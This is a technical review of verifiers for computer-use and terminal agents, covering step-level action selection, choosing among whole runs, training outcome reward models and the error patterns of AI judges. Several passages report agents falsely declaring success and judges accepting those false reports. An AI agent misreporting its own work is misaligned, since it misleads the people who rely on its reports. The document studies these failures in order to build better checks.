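Kang and colleagues timed a small terminal agent on two benchmarks. On their version of TerminalBench-Lite, which has 98 tasks, the typical task took 21 steps and 7.2 minutes, and one task in ten took more than 13 minutes. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, the typical task took 10.5 minutes and the longest averaged an hour. These times exclude setting up the environment and checking the result.

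If three runs of a seven-minute task happen in parallel, the user waits for the slowest one, and the developer pays for about 22 minutes of agent time. If they happen one after another, the user waits the full 22 minutes. With early stopping, the earlier example that averaged 1.75 runs would take about 13 minutes, both for the user's wait and in agent time. A developer can also start three runs together and cancel the rest as soon as the verifier accepts a finished one.

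Another possible advantage of sequential runs is that a later attempt can use what an earlier one found out. Kang and colleagues tested Sequential Refine, in which a model summarises a finished run and the agent starts afresh with that summary. Their agent was TMAX-9B, an open nine-billion-parameter model trained for terminal work. One round of refinement raised its success rate from 50.0% to 55.1%. Best-of-three with TMAX-9B as its own judge reached the same figure but needed three runs instead of two. Further rounds of refinement hardly helped, giving 56.5% and then 55.8%. Attempts in Sequential Refine are not independent, so the earlier formulas don't apply to them.

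### Choosing single steps

*Beyond Binary* (2026) gives a general definition of step-level selection for screen agents. In practice it works as follows.

1. Give the agent the instruction, the history so far and the current screenshot.
2. Sample N candidate actions without executing any of them.
3. Have a verifier score each candidate, using the same information.
4. Execute the highest-scoring candidate and discard the rest.
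5. Take a new screenshot and go back to step 1, until the agent finishes or reaches the step limit.

The procedure needs one machine and one run. A process reward model, which many papers call a critic or a judge, scores the candidates.

Small improvements at each step can add up. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single wrong step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time succeeds on 54% of its runs, and raising that accuracy to 98% raises its success rate to 67%. This example exaggerates the effect, because real agents recover from many of their mistakes. Choosing at every step also gives a poor verifier 20 opportunities to replace a good action with a bad one.

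Four systems show the range of designs. In GTA1, Yang and colleagues split the agent into a planner and a model that turns the chosen proposal into pixel coordinates. The planner, OpenAI's o3 in the main experiments, writes eight proposals in words, such as clicking the "Format" button, and a judge picks one. The judge can be the planner model with a different prompt.

*V-Droid* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists the possible actions at each step instead of sampling them. A phone screen offers a limited number of actions, so a simple program can read Android's own description of the screen and list every available tap, long press, scroll and text entry. It adds actions that are always possible, such as going back or declaring the task complete. This gives about 50 candidates per step on average. A trained verifier is prompted to judge whether each candidate would help complete the task,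 and the candidate's score depends on how likely the verifier is to answer "Yes". If the highest-scoring action requires text, such as the wording of a message, another model writes it afterwards.

*GUI-PRA* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompted model to judge eight candidates from a phone agent, and gives the model extra information to judge them with. The model first selects relevant rules from a list of 64, for example that a form's required fields must be complete before the agent submits it. It can then list the elements on the screen, locate a particular one or zoom in on an area before it scores the candidates.

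Mid-Harness samples eight commands at each step of a terminal task. Kang and colleagues kept the agent the same and varied the verifier.

| System | Candidates per step | Verifier | Benchmark | Without selection | With selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTA1, Yang and colleagues | 8 | o3, prompted | OSWorld, 100 steps | 43.4% | 45.2% |
| V-Droid, Dai and colleagues | all available, about 50 | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | AndroidWorld | 27.4% | 47.4% |
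| GUI-PRA, Xiong and colleagues | 8 | Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted, with visual tools | AndroidWorld | 47.6% | 54.7% |
| Mid-Harness, Kang and colleagues | 8 | TMAX-9B, prompted | TerminalBench-Lite | 50.0% | 54.8% |
| Mid-Harness, Kang and colleagues | 8 | TMAX-9B, trained | TerminalBench-Lite | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Mid-Harness, Kang and colleagues | 8 | GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | TerminalBench-Lite | 50.0% | 68.0% |

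The gains are not comparable across systems because the agents and benchmarks differ. GTA1's gain was small. With a limit of 50 steps, eight proposals per step raised success from 41.3% to 43.4%, the same rate the agent achieved with one proposal per step and a limit of 100. Selection helped a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, more. It did better with 32 proposals per step and 15 steps than with one proposal per step and 100 steps. Because the agent samples its proposals at the same time, the shorter run also saved the user a good deal of waiting.

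The V-Droid row compares two versions of Llama-3.1-8B that Dai and colleagues trained on the same 1,100 task steps, one to write actions and the other to score them. A third version, which read the whole list of actions and gave the number of the best one, reached 35.8%. The comparison somewhat favours the scoring version, because every wrong alternative at a step gave it another training example. With twice as much data, V-Droid reached 59.5% on AndroidWorld, whose apps it had seen in training. It scored 38.3% and 49% on two benchmarks whose apps the researchers had kept out of the training data.

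V-Droid is also fast, taking about 0.7 seconds per decision on two consumer graphics cards, even with 50 candidates. Its verifier produces only one word per candidate, and the prompts for a given screen are nearly identical, so the system can reuse most of the computation. GUI-PRA takes about 18 seconds per decision, with 6.5 spent generating its eight candidates and the rest judging them.

### Better verifier or more candidates

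The terminal experiments give the clearest evidence that the gain from repeating single steps depends on the verifier. TMAX-9B had a success rate of 50.0% without any selection. When it read all its candidate commands in one prompt and chose among them itself, the rate was 49.3% with four candidates and 51.0% with eight, so the extra sampling made almost no difference. When GPT-5.6 Sol chose among TMAX-9B's commands in the same way, the rates were 64.6% and 68.0%. The better verifier added 15 to 17 points, while doubling the number of candidates added two or three. TMAX-9B was evidently proposing useful commands but could not pick them out.

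GPT-5.6 Sol is a far stronger model than TMAX-9B, so a developer who pays to call it at every step might do better to let it operate the terminal itself. The cheaper verifiers recovered only part of the gain. TMAX-9B did better when it compared two candidates at a time, reaching 54.8%, but this took 22 to 25 comparisons per step instead of one call and increased the verifier's output from about 600 tokens per run to about 126,000. Kang and colleagues then trained a copy of TMAX-9B on 117,000 comparisons made by GPT-5.6 Sol, which raised the rate to 57.1%, only seven more successes in 294 runs. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the trained verifier did slightly worse than the untrained one. However, training also helped on TerminalBench-Lite with a smaller and a larger TMAX model, which makes the evidence for it a little stronger.

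GUI-PRA reports similar results. A plain judge, which scored the eight candidates from the screenshot alone, raised success on AndroidWorld from 47.6% to 49.6%. Averaging three of its scores for each candidate gave 48.3%. With the rules and visual tools, success reached 54.7%, so better evidence helped but repeated scoring did not. With an older agent, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the plain judge slightly lowered success, from 20.3% to 19.8%.

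Pass@N limits what a verifier can gain by choosing between finished runs, but it does not limit step-level selection in the same way. When Xiong and colleagues ran their agent eight times on each task without a judge, at least one run succeeded on 56.0% of the tasks. GUI-PRA came close to that in a single run. It could in principle have gone higher, because a guided run can combine good actions that never occurred together in an unguided run. This happened in the terminal experiments, where the trained step verifier raised the share of tasks solved at least once in three runs from 69.4% to 75.5%.

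### Committing to one plan

Step-level selection can fail because the alternatives are gone once the agent has executed an action, and a bad plan may look sensible one step at a time. Suppose an agent has to merge two long spreadsheets and starts copying the rows by hand. Copying the next row is reasonable at every step, so the verifier approves it each time, and the agent reaches the step limit halfway down the sheet. If the agent had made several whole runs, one of them might have started with a formula.

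A program that solves mathematics problems can write out several complete solutions before it commits to one. Yang and colleagues point out that screen agents can't look ahead this way, because they can't undo the effects of many of their actions. A verifier that judges single steps also has to assess an action before seeing its result, while one that judges finished runs can see what the action did. In the terminal experiments, a second model reviewed cases where the trained verifier had disagreed with GPT-5.6 Sol. About two-thirds of the cases it classed as clear mistakes by the trained verifier concerned what a command meant or whether it would run in the current environment.

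An agent can undo some of its steps, but not others, such as sending an email. Dai and colleagues added examples to V-Droid's training data in which the phone was on the wrong screen and the right action was to reverse the previous one, usually by going back. These examples made up about 2.5% of the data, and a larger share made the agent press "back" repeatedly. Adding them raised success on AndroidWorld from 52.2% to 59.5% and lengthened the average run from 10.3 to 11.6 steps.

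The best argument for choosing single steps is that it needs no resets, duplicate machines or spare accounts, so it can work on the user's own computer. It can also stop a harmful action before it happens, whereas a verifier of finished runs can only detect the mistake afterwards, such as a payment to the wrong person. In one AndroidWorld task, the agent must fill in a new contact's details but not save them. GUI-PRA's judge chose to end the task once the details were filled in, instead of letting the agent press "Save".

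That protection depends on the quality of the verifier and the candidates. The basic procedure always executes the highest-scoring action, even if all eight are harmful, so a developer who wants a safeguard needs to set a score below which the agent stops and asks. Kang and colleagues recommend keeping restricted permissions and human approval for irreversible actions in any case.

Where resets are possible, a developer can use both methods. In the terminal experiments, one run with the trained step verifier matched best-of-five over whole runs, at about a third of the estimated token cost. This comparison slightly favors step selection, because the untrained TMAX-9B judged the whole runs. When both methods used untrained verifiers, step selection in one run succeeded 54.8% of the time and best-of-three 55.1%. Combining them raised success to 61.2%, or to 66.3% with the trained step verifier.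 But choosing among whole runs can lower success if the judge is too weak. For the four-billion-parameter TMAX model, best-of-three without step selection reduced the success rate from 38.8% to 34.7%.

### Why the candidates must differ

A verifier can only choose among the actions an agent samples, so it can't help if they are all the same or all wrong. If the right action at a difficult step has a 20% chance of appearing in each sample, eight samples will include it 83% of the time. That falls to 34% if the chance per sample is 5%, and to only 8% if it is 1%. Yang and colleagues show two failures in which the judge picked a wrong action because every proposed action was wrong. In one, a user wanted Google to display 50 results per page, which was impossible, but none of the proposals reflected this. In the other, the planner lacked the knowledge to add a note in LibreOffice's presentation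 program.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?*, found that phone agents often give a verifier little to choose from. They trained world models, which predict the next screen from the current one and a proposed action, to provide some of the foresight the agents lack. On AndroidWorld, the agent proposed three actions at each step, the world model predicted the result of each, and Gemini 3 Flash scored them.

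When Gemini 3 Flash also acted as the agent, short text predictions of what would change on the screen raised its success rate from 50.6% to 66.6%. They raised GPT-5.4's rate from 56.0% to 63.8%. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 40.1% to 44.6% in a simple agent framework. In a more elaborate framework, where Qwen3-VL-8B already succeeded on 57.2% of the tasks, the text predictions lowered its rate to 55.2%, and other forms of prediction lowered it to about 51%.

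Xu and colleagues trace part of this difference to how much the agents' proposals varied. They measured entropy, which is zero if a model always gives the same answer and higher if its answers are more spread out. For Qwen3-VL-8B, entropy averaged 0.15 and 0.08 on two sets of phone tasks, compared with 0.26 on multiple-choice questions about images and 0.34 on a test of using software tools. The model's choices varied little even when they were wrong. On recorded phone tasks, its first action was correct 66.6% of the time, and at least one of three samples was correct 69.6% of the time, so even a perfect verifier could have raised accuracy by only three points. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 46.4% and 71.6%, a possible gain of 25 points.

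The study also suggests spending effort on the steps where the model is uncertain, since steps with higher entropy tended to be less accurate. In one experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B used the world model's prediction to reconsider its action only when it was uncertain, which was about one step in eight. Step accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 56.5% when the model used the same kind of prediction to choose between sampled actions, and reconsidering took less than a third as many tokens.

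### Adding variety

The simplest way to get more varied candidates is to raise the sampling temperature. A language model gives each possible output $i$ a score $z_i$ and chooses it with a probability proportional to

$$e^{z_i/T}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. If a model has only two possible actions, with probabilities of 95% and 5% at $T = 1$, then raising $T$ to 2 changes these to 81% and 19%. The chance that eight samples include the less likely action rises from 34% to 81%. In reality a model writes an action in many small pieces, and a high temperature also produces more malformed commands and clicks in the wrong place. The researchers stayed with moderate settings: 0.8 for TMAX-9B in Mid-Harness, and 1.0 with eight different random seeds in GUI-PRA.

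Drawing more samples also improves accuracy, but it takes more computation. Xu and colleagues tried up to 16 candidates per step, and accuracy was still rising at 16 when the verifier received predicted screens as images. The gains were smaller with text predictions because the descriptions became hard to tell apart as their number grew.

A developer can also vary the attempts by changing the prompt. If the prompt asks for several different actions in one reply, the model can make the second unlike the first, which it cannot do when each action is sampled independently. Other prompts might suggest a different approach, such as using menus instead of keyboard shortcuts. For whole runs, the developer can vary the initial instructions so that each run begins with a different plan.

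Using different models also adds variety, since models with different training often make different mistakes. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues tried mixing models when repeating whole runs on desktop tasks.

Listing every possible action, as V-Droid does, keeps the agent's habits from limiting the options. Xu and colleagues tested a similar idea on recorded phone tasks by predicting what would happen for each of the roughly 35 elements on a screen before Qwen3-VL-8B chose an action. With these predictions, the model chose correctly on 70.4% of the steps, while nine ordinary samples contained a correct action on only 66.0%. However, the method used about 55 times as many tokens as an ordinary decision and requires a complete list of the elements.

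Removing duplicates before calling the verifier is worthwhile whatever the source of the candidates. Mid-Harness discards exact duplicate commands and skips the verifier if only one command remains. Clicks are harder to compare, because two different pairs of coordinates may fall on the same button. GTA1 avoids this problem by having the judge choose between actions described in words and working out the coordinates afterwards.

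However, most unusual candidates will be wrong, so an inaccurate verifier may choose better from a few ordinary candidates than from many varied ones.

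## Training a verifier to judge recorded runs

Developers make an outcome reward model by training a general-purpose model on recorded runs whose outcomes are already known. Cobbe and colleagues used a similar procedure for mathematics in 2021. The main difference is the input, since a computer-use run can contain a hundred screenshots instead of a few lines of mathematical working.

1. Collect runs from several agents on many tasks, including runs by the agent that the verifier will later judge.
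2. Label each run as a success or a failure, using a benchmark checker, human reviewers or a stronger model.
3. Balance successes and failures, so that the verifier cannot do well by always giving the commoner answer.
4. Fine-tune a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text) to read the instruction and the recorded run and answer "yes" or "no".
5. Use the probability of "yes" as the run's score.
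6. Test the verifier on tasks that were not in its training data.

### An early verifier for coding agents

Pan, Wang and colleagues applied this recipe to coding agents in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2025, first released in December 2024). SWE-Gym is a set of 2,438 real software issues from 11 Python projects, with unit tests that label each run automatically. The researchers had 443 successful runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 875 by their own agent, a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They added an equal number of failed runs from each group, for a total of 2,636. The runs are all text, so the verifier could be another copy of the same Qwen model.

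The score compares the probabilities that the trained model gives to its two possible answers:

$$s = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

If "yes" has a probability of 60% and "no" has 20%, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75. Because half of the training runs were successes, even a well-calibrated verifier's score equals the chance of success only if the agent succeeds half the time. For an agent that succeeds on 20% of its runs, odds of three to one become three to four, or a 43% chance of success. Best-of-N needs only the ranking, which stays the same, but a developer who uses early stopping has to account for the agent's success rate when setting the threshold.

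Pan and colleagues then used the verifier to choose among runs on SWE-bench Verified. A single run solved 20.6% of the issues, the verifier's choice from eight runs solved 29.8%, and its choice from 16 solved 32.0%. At least one run succeeded on 37.8% of the issues with eight runs and on 42.8% with 16, which is what a perfect verifier would have scored. The verifier therefore achieved about half of the possible gain in both cases.

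Extra runs also helped more with a larger verifier. In an experiment with another agent framework, results stopped improving after four runs with a 7-billion-parameter verifier, but were still improving at eight with a 32-billion-parameter one.

Balancing successes and failures does not help much if the successes come from easy tasks and the failures from hard ones. The verifier can then learn to recognise easy tasks, which is useless for choosing among runs of the same task. In the separate experiment, Pan and colleagues therefore kept at most two successful runs per task. A developer could go further and train mainly on tasks that have both successful and failed runs, where the verifier has to learn what distinguishes a good run from a bad one.

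### Getting the labels

Benchmark checkers are the cheapest source of labels, but they exist only for benchmark tasks. Some also give wrong labels, and a verifier trained on those labels learns some of the checkers' mistakes. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared checkers' labels on about 1,000 computer-use runs with the verdicts of a prompted judge built on OpenAI's Codex agent. The two disagreed on 71 runs. People who reviewed those runs without knowing which verdict was the judge's agreed with the judge more often than with the checker.

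Human labels are better but take many hours to produce. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 1,019 runs on the web, phones, Ubuntu and Windows. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements. The work took about 800 hours.

In *MobileRL*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used strong commercial models to label runs in which several models of medium ability attempted phone tasks. They had generated 1,103 training tasks for the apps in AndroidLab, a phone benchmark, but had no checkers for them. Each judge received a description of each action and a single image combining all the run's screenshots, with green crosses marking taps and red text showing what the agent had typed. It wrote out its reasoning before giving a score of 0 or 1. The majority of three scores became the label.

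The researchers also included runs on the benchmark's 138 test tasks. Each task's checker supplied the label, and the researchers kept only the model reasoning that agreed with that label. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model on several thousand labelled examples to write the reasoning as well as the verdict. Its accuracy was 86% on 1,000 runs with verified labels. That figure is probably a little high, because they used the same runs to pick the best version of the model, and the model may have seen some of the tasks in training. They used the verifier to filter training data and to reward the agent during reinforcement learning, but did not test it at choosing among runs.

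Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested 27 prompted models as judges and found that they were too lenient. The models often accepted failed runs in which the agent had declared success, and much less often rejected successful runs. A majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most judges share, so training a verifier on such models' votes is likely to pass on their leniency, which is particularly harmful for selection.

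Failures can also be scarce. Large public collections of computer-use recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, because people recorded them to train agents. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, made failures from these recordings by changing the instruction instead of the run. For example, a recording of someone making a heading bold becomes a failure if the instruction asks for italics. GPT-5.2 wrote a plausible instruction that the recording did not satisfy, explained the mismatch and named the step where it became clear. The researchers then checked the results by hand. This method produces failures without recording new runs, but an agent trying to follow an instruction fails in other ways, such as missing the last cell of a column.

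### From a yes or no to a finer score

A verifier can judge more accurately if it writes out its reasoning first, but this makes the probability of "yes" less useful as a score. The reasoning usually reaches a conclusion before the model gives its verdict, so the probability tends to be close to 0 or 1, and many runs tie for first place.

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains a verifier to judge coding runs by predicting what the unit tests would report if someone ran them. The verifier writes out its reasoning and a full test report, then gives a verdict. In a comparison using 4,000 training examples, reasoning raised accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%. Sun, Song and colleagues ask for the verdict three times and take the average, which gives each run a score of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

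The benefit of averaging repeated verdicts depends on how independent their errors are. The 32-billion-parameter verifier had 77.0% recall, and its reported accuracy and precision imply a false-positive rate of about 27%. By the odds formula, one "yes" therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 2.9. Three "yes" verdicts would multiply the odds by about 24 (2.9 cubed) if their errors were independent, but the extra two would add nothing if the verifier misread the same detail every time. The true figure lies between these extremes and depends on the task. Averaging did not help in the phone experiments by Xiong and colleagues.

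On SWE-bench Verified, the SWE-World agent solved 55.0% of the issues with one run and 68.2% when the verifier chose from eight. Two older verifiers, which scored the same runs by the probability of a "yes" answer, reached 59.4% and 59.6%. One levelled off after about five runs, and the other's results fluctuated after three.

However, the SWE-World verifier had a major advantage because its input included the issue's unit tests and the reference solution written by human developers. An ordinary request comes with neither. The result shows how well a verifier can select when it has the tests and a correct solution, but it is little evidence of how well a verifier would select with only the request and the recorded run. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, since the verifiers differed in their training and input too.

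Wan and colleagues train a verifier that rates each computer-use run from 0 to 100 on seven aspects, including how much of the task is complete and how reliable the evidence of success and of failure is. A small regression model combines the seven ratings into one score, which is finer than a single verdict and doesn't require the verifier to judge the run repeatedly.

### Judging a run as a video

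The SWE-Gym and SWE-World results measure how well the verifiers select runs, because unit tests checked the runs they chose. The results for trained computer-use verifiers mostly measure agreement, meaning how often the verdict matches a label, and a verifier with high agreement can still select runs poorly.

Song and colleagues report the fullest agreement results. Their verifier, ExeVRM, receives only the instruction and a video made from one screenshot per action. It doesn't see the agent's reasoning or action list, so it can judge any agent the same way. This also means an agent's confident but false account of its work cannot mislead it.

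The training set has about 53,000 videos. About 23,000 are human demonstrations on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, and 7,000 come from another collection that also covers Android. The researchers mixed in enough rewritten instructions to make half of these examples failures. The other 23,000 videos are attempts by 30 agents at 361 OSWorld tasks, and the benchmark's checkers labeled 32% of these attempts as successes.

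Small text and slight changes on the screen often show whether a run succeeded, but long videos detailed enough to capture them take up a lot of memory. The system therefore discards parts of each picture before the language model processes it. One filter removes large uniform areas, such as an empty background. Another removes patches that have not changed since an earlier screenshot, such as a toolbar. These filters allowed the researchers to increase the height of the images from 360 to 720 pixels, which raised the eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 81.5% to 84.7% and its recall from 80.5% to 87.7%.

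The test set has 789 videos, about half of them successes. Roughly a quarter are attempts by real agents at ten OSWorld tasks.

| Verifier | Accuracy, all videos | Precision, all videos | Recall, all videos | Accuracy, agents on OSWorld | Precision, agents on OSWorld | Recall, agents on OSWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExeVRM 8B, trained | 84.7% | 82.9% | 87.7% | 82.5% | 85.9% | 77.7% |
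| Seed-2.0 Pro, prompted | 80.3% | 83.9% | 74.7% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, prompted | 75.1% | 74.2% | 76.7% | 80.4% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 75.0% | 82.7% | 66.5% | 82.5% | 85.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, prompted | 67.7% | 77.6% | 49.9% | 71.4% | 74.4% | 64.9% |

Training made ExeVRM 17 points more accurate overall than Qwen3-VL 8B, the model it started from, and 11 points more accurate on the OSWorld attempts. ExeVRM also beat every prompted model overall, but on the OSWorld attempts ByteDance's Seed-2.0 Pro was 2.6 points more accurate. That gap is only about five videos, too few to show that Seed-2.0 Pro is better, but it suggests that ExeVRM's overall lead comes from the other videos. The failures among those are mostly recordings with rewritten instructions, like those in ExeVRM's training data.

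The OSWorld attempts are also the closest to a selection problem, because they include many runs of the same few tasks. About half of the attempts succeeded, and the two verifiers had nearly equal precision. By the earlier formula, an agent that succeeds on half its runs would approach a success rate of about 0.85 with either verifier. ExeVRM would need slightly more runs because it rejects more successes. Song and colleagues did not test this by having ExeVRM choose among runs.

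### What verifiers get wrong on desktop runs

*CUARewardBench* (Tencent Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) looked more closely at verifiers' mistakes. It has 272 desktop runs by seven agents on OSWorld tasks. Human reviewers judged that 139 succeeded and 133 failed. The benchmark leaves out tasks that no agent solved or that nearly all of them solved. It also has labels for 346 important steps, including some good steps in failed runs and bad steps in successful ones.

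The best of the seven open models tested was GLM-4.5V, a general model with 106 billion parameters. It judged 82.0% of the runs correctly when asked only whether the task was complete, and 80.1% with a stricter prompt that also asked for unnecessary steps and the first mistake. Judging single steps was harder, and no model got more than 68% of them right.

The stricter prompt would probably be better for selection despite its lower accuracy. It reduced the false-positive rate from 29.3% to 16.5%, but also reduced recall from 92.8% to 77.0%. For an agent that succeeds on half its runs, the earlier formula gives almost the same success rate with three runs, 0.72 for the simple prompt and 0.73 for the strict one. With ten runs, it gives 0.76 for the simple prompt and 0.82 for the strict one.

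The researchers examined 53 of GLM-4.5V's mistakes under the stricter prompt.

| Kind of mistake | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 35.8% | The model saw that the agent had set the decimal separator correctly, then argued itself out of that conclusion |
| Reading the screen | 30.2% | The agent struck through a line of text except for its last few characters, and the model did not notice the gap |
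| Working out the action | 17.0% | The agent clicked "OK" in a dialog box, but the model thought it had not |
| Knowledge of the software | 15.1% | The agent magnified the whole screen when the user had asked for larger text, and the model did not know that Ubuntu has separate settings for these |
| Evidence missing from the screenshots | 1.9% | The agent compressed an image to under 600 KB, but no screenshot showed the file size |

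A better model could avoid most of these mistakes with the same screenshots. A simple change to the input would help with some of the others, such as marking the position of each click on the screenshot, as Xu, Liu and colleagues did for taps. Wan and colleagues found that verdicts became less accurate as they added screenshots from the same run, even though the decisive one was always present. Their verifier therefore first turns the run into a written timeline, then looks at individual screenshots to answer specific questions.

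The importance of reasoning also affects which model a developer should start from. *CUARewardBench* found mixed results for models already trained to operate computers. With the stricter prompt, GUI-OWL-32B, a computer-use model built on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, was 73.2% accurate, compared with 75.4% for the original model, and its reasoning was much shorter. At seven billion parameters, where the original model reasoned poorly, the computer-use version was the better judge.

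The Youtu-Agent Team also combined three verdicts from two models and two prompts, counting a run as a success or a failure only if all three agreed. Precision rose to 89.8%, but the method accepted only 56.8% of the successes and left about a third of the runs undecided. This trade-off can be reasonable for early stopping, since an undecided verdict just means another run. The team measured only agreement, not how much the method would improve selection.

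### Training a verifier or prompting a general model

A trained verifier is much cheaper to run than a large frontier model. Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B on nearly 100,000 judgements with written reasoning. Both cost 30 to 60 times less than the frontier models whose accuracy they approached. Wan and colleagues report that their nine-billion-parameter model, SeekJudge, costs hundreds of times less than a large commercial model.

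This saving matters most in reinforcement learning, which can need millions of verdicts, whereas choosing among five runs needs only five. If a run costs $1 and a verdict from a strong general model costs 10 cents, five runs and their verdicts cost $5.50, and even a free verifier would save only 9% of that. The developer would also have to pay to collect and label runs and to train the verifier, so a trained verifier makes sense mainly for a system that handles very many requests, or for private data that the developer cannot send to an outside company.

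The cheaper models are also less accurate on difficult runs. Wan and colleagues collected runs of 278 tasks in 177 applications, choosing runs whose screenshots left the outcome unclear. They compared verifiers by F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human expert | 80.3% | 84.1% | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, prompted | 87.2% | 70.3% | 77.9 |
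| SeekJudge-9B, trained | 68.6% | 80.8% | 74.2 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B, trained | 74.2% | 63.4% | 68.4 |

SeekJudge-9B's F1 is within four points of GPT-5.5's, but its precision, which limits how much an agent can gain from many runs, is almost 19 points lower. A higher score threshold would close some of this gap but reduce recall. The test also puts SeekJudge-9B at some disadvantage, because Wan and colleagues selected the runs on which its teacher models were least certain. Even strong general models are unreliable on hard cases. On the 284 most difficult runs in OSReward, the best prompted judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52%.

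A verifier with narrow training data is particularly at risk of misjudging runs in unfamiliar applications. *CUARewardBench* evaluates one trained on 860 runs of 43 tasks, all in the Chrome browser. Its accuracy across ten categories of software was 54.8%, compared with 59.6% for the same model before this training. Training reduced how often it accepted runs, from 50.4% to 20.1% of successes and from 30.8% to 9.0% of failures.

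This reluctance gives the trained version a higher limit, but an agent would need many runs to benefit. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the earlier formula gives limits of 0.69 for the trained version and 0.62 for the untrained one. With five runs, the trained version reaches only 0.59 and the untrained one 0.61. A general model was trained on a much wider range of software, although the Ubuntu text-size mistake shows that it has gaps too.

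A trained verifier also becomes less reliable as the agent changes. The best evidence comes from the SWE-Gym experiments, where Pan and colleagues varied the source of the training runs. With eight runs to choose from, a verifier trained on a mixture of the agent's own runs and those of Claude and GPT-4o achieved a success rate of about 27%. A verifier trained only on Claude and GPT-4o runs levelled off at about 22%, barely above the 20.6% from a single run, because it had not learned to recognise enough of the mistakes made by the agent it had to judge. A developer who upgrades an agent faces a similar problem, since all the verifier's training runs come from the old agent.

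The new agent may also succeed in ways that the verifier mistakes for failure. Song and colleagues report that ExeVRM sometimes rejects long runs in which the agent tries several things before one works, such as clicking neighbouring spreadsheet cells before selecting the right one. An agent that gets better at recovering from its mistakes will produce more runs like this.

The remedy is to keep adding labelled runs by the current agent, both successes and failures, and retrain the verifier. This requires a continuing source of labels, and checkers also become outdated. Wan and colleagues point out that an application update can break the script that reads the application's data, and that the right answer to a question about a live website can change.

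A prompted model needs no retraining, and the developer can replace it whenever a better one comes out. Song and colleagues tested ExeVRM against GPT-5.2 in a comparison published in March 2026, and by July Wan and colleagues were using GPT-5.5. The developer still has to remeasure the error rates after each replacement, because a new model may be stricter or more lenient with the same prompt.

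## Several verifiers tested on the same phone runs

Studies of how well a verifier selects runs usually use their own agents and tasks, so a larger gain in one study may come from better runs rather than a better verifier. In *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having four verifiers choose from the same runs. The team, several of whom had built GUI-PRA, recorded ten runs on each of 113 AndroidWorld tasks. All four verifiers used Qwen3-VL-32B without further training, so they differed only in their prompts, their procedures and the evidence they selected.

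### The pool of runs

For each task, Qwen3-VL-8B produced eight runs and the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B produced two. According to AndroidWorld's checkers, 584 of the 1,130 runs succeeded. The researchers shuffled each task's runs once and gave them to every verifier in the same order, without saying which model produced each run.

They mixed the models because one model's runs left little to choose from.

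| Runs in the pool | All runs failed | All runs succeeded | Mixed-outcome tasks | Average success rate | At least one success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 by the smaller model | 48 tasks | 44 tasks | 21 tasks | 51.4% | 57.5% |
| 2 by the larger model | 46 tasks | 52 tasks | 15 tasks | 52.7% | 59.3% |
| All 10 | 32 tasks | 29 tasks | 52 tasks | 51.7% | 71.7% |

Even a perfect verifier could have gained only six percentage points from the smaller model's runs alone. This fits the finding by Xu and colleagues that Qwen3-VL-8B tends to repeat its choices. Two runs by the larger model raised the possible gain to 20 points because that model succeeded on different tasks, although it was hardly more successful on average.

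A developer who repeats a single agent should therefore expect smaller gains than those in this study. Adding a few runs by a second model may help more than adding more runs by the first.

### Four ways to prompt one model

The DigiRL judge has the simplest procedure. In the version that Xiong and colleagues tested, the model reads up to ten screenshots and gives its verdict in one call. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DigiRL*, built the judge to reward a phone agent during training, using Gemini 1.5 Pro and a few labelled examples. They reported an average error of 2.8% against human judgement, and supported this figure by comparing the success rates that the judge and human reviewers gave each agent. A wrongly accepted run can cancel out a wrongly rejected one in that comparison, so close agreement is weak evidence that single verdicts are correct.

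Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) also wanted a judge for training, and designed the one in *ZeroGUI* to avoid false positives. The original judge is given every screenshot but none of the agent's own words, and accepts a run only if four separate model calls all return a verdict of success. In a test on hand-labelled desktop runs, adding the agent's words raised recall from 61.7% to 74.5% but cut precision from 53.7% to 44.3%, because the model accepted false reports of success. Voting raised precision to 61.5% but cut recall to 51.1%. Xiong's team instead used the last ten screenshots and a majority of the four votes.

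*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among four roles, all played by the same model. A selector picks the steps that matter, such as opening the camera and taking the photo. A verifier checks each of these against the screenshots before and after it. A reviewer looks for gaps, such as a file that the agent never saved, and can send the selector and verifier back to check. Finally, a judge considers the whole exchange and accepts or rejects the run.

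The reviewer makes OS-Themis stricter. In a test with Qwen3-VL-235B, it raised precision from 85.7% to 92.8% and lowered recall from 88.4% to 82.3%. Li and colleagues preferred this reviewer to a milder one because rewarding failed runs during training teaches the agent bad habits.

AdaptRubric, the new verifier in the study, writes down what counts as success before it looks at the run.

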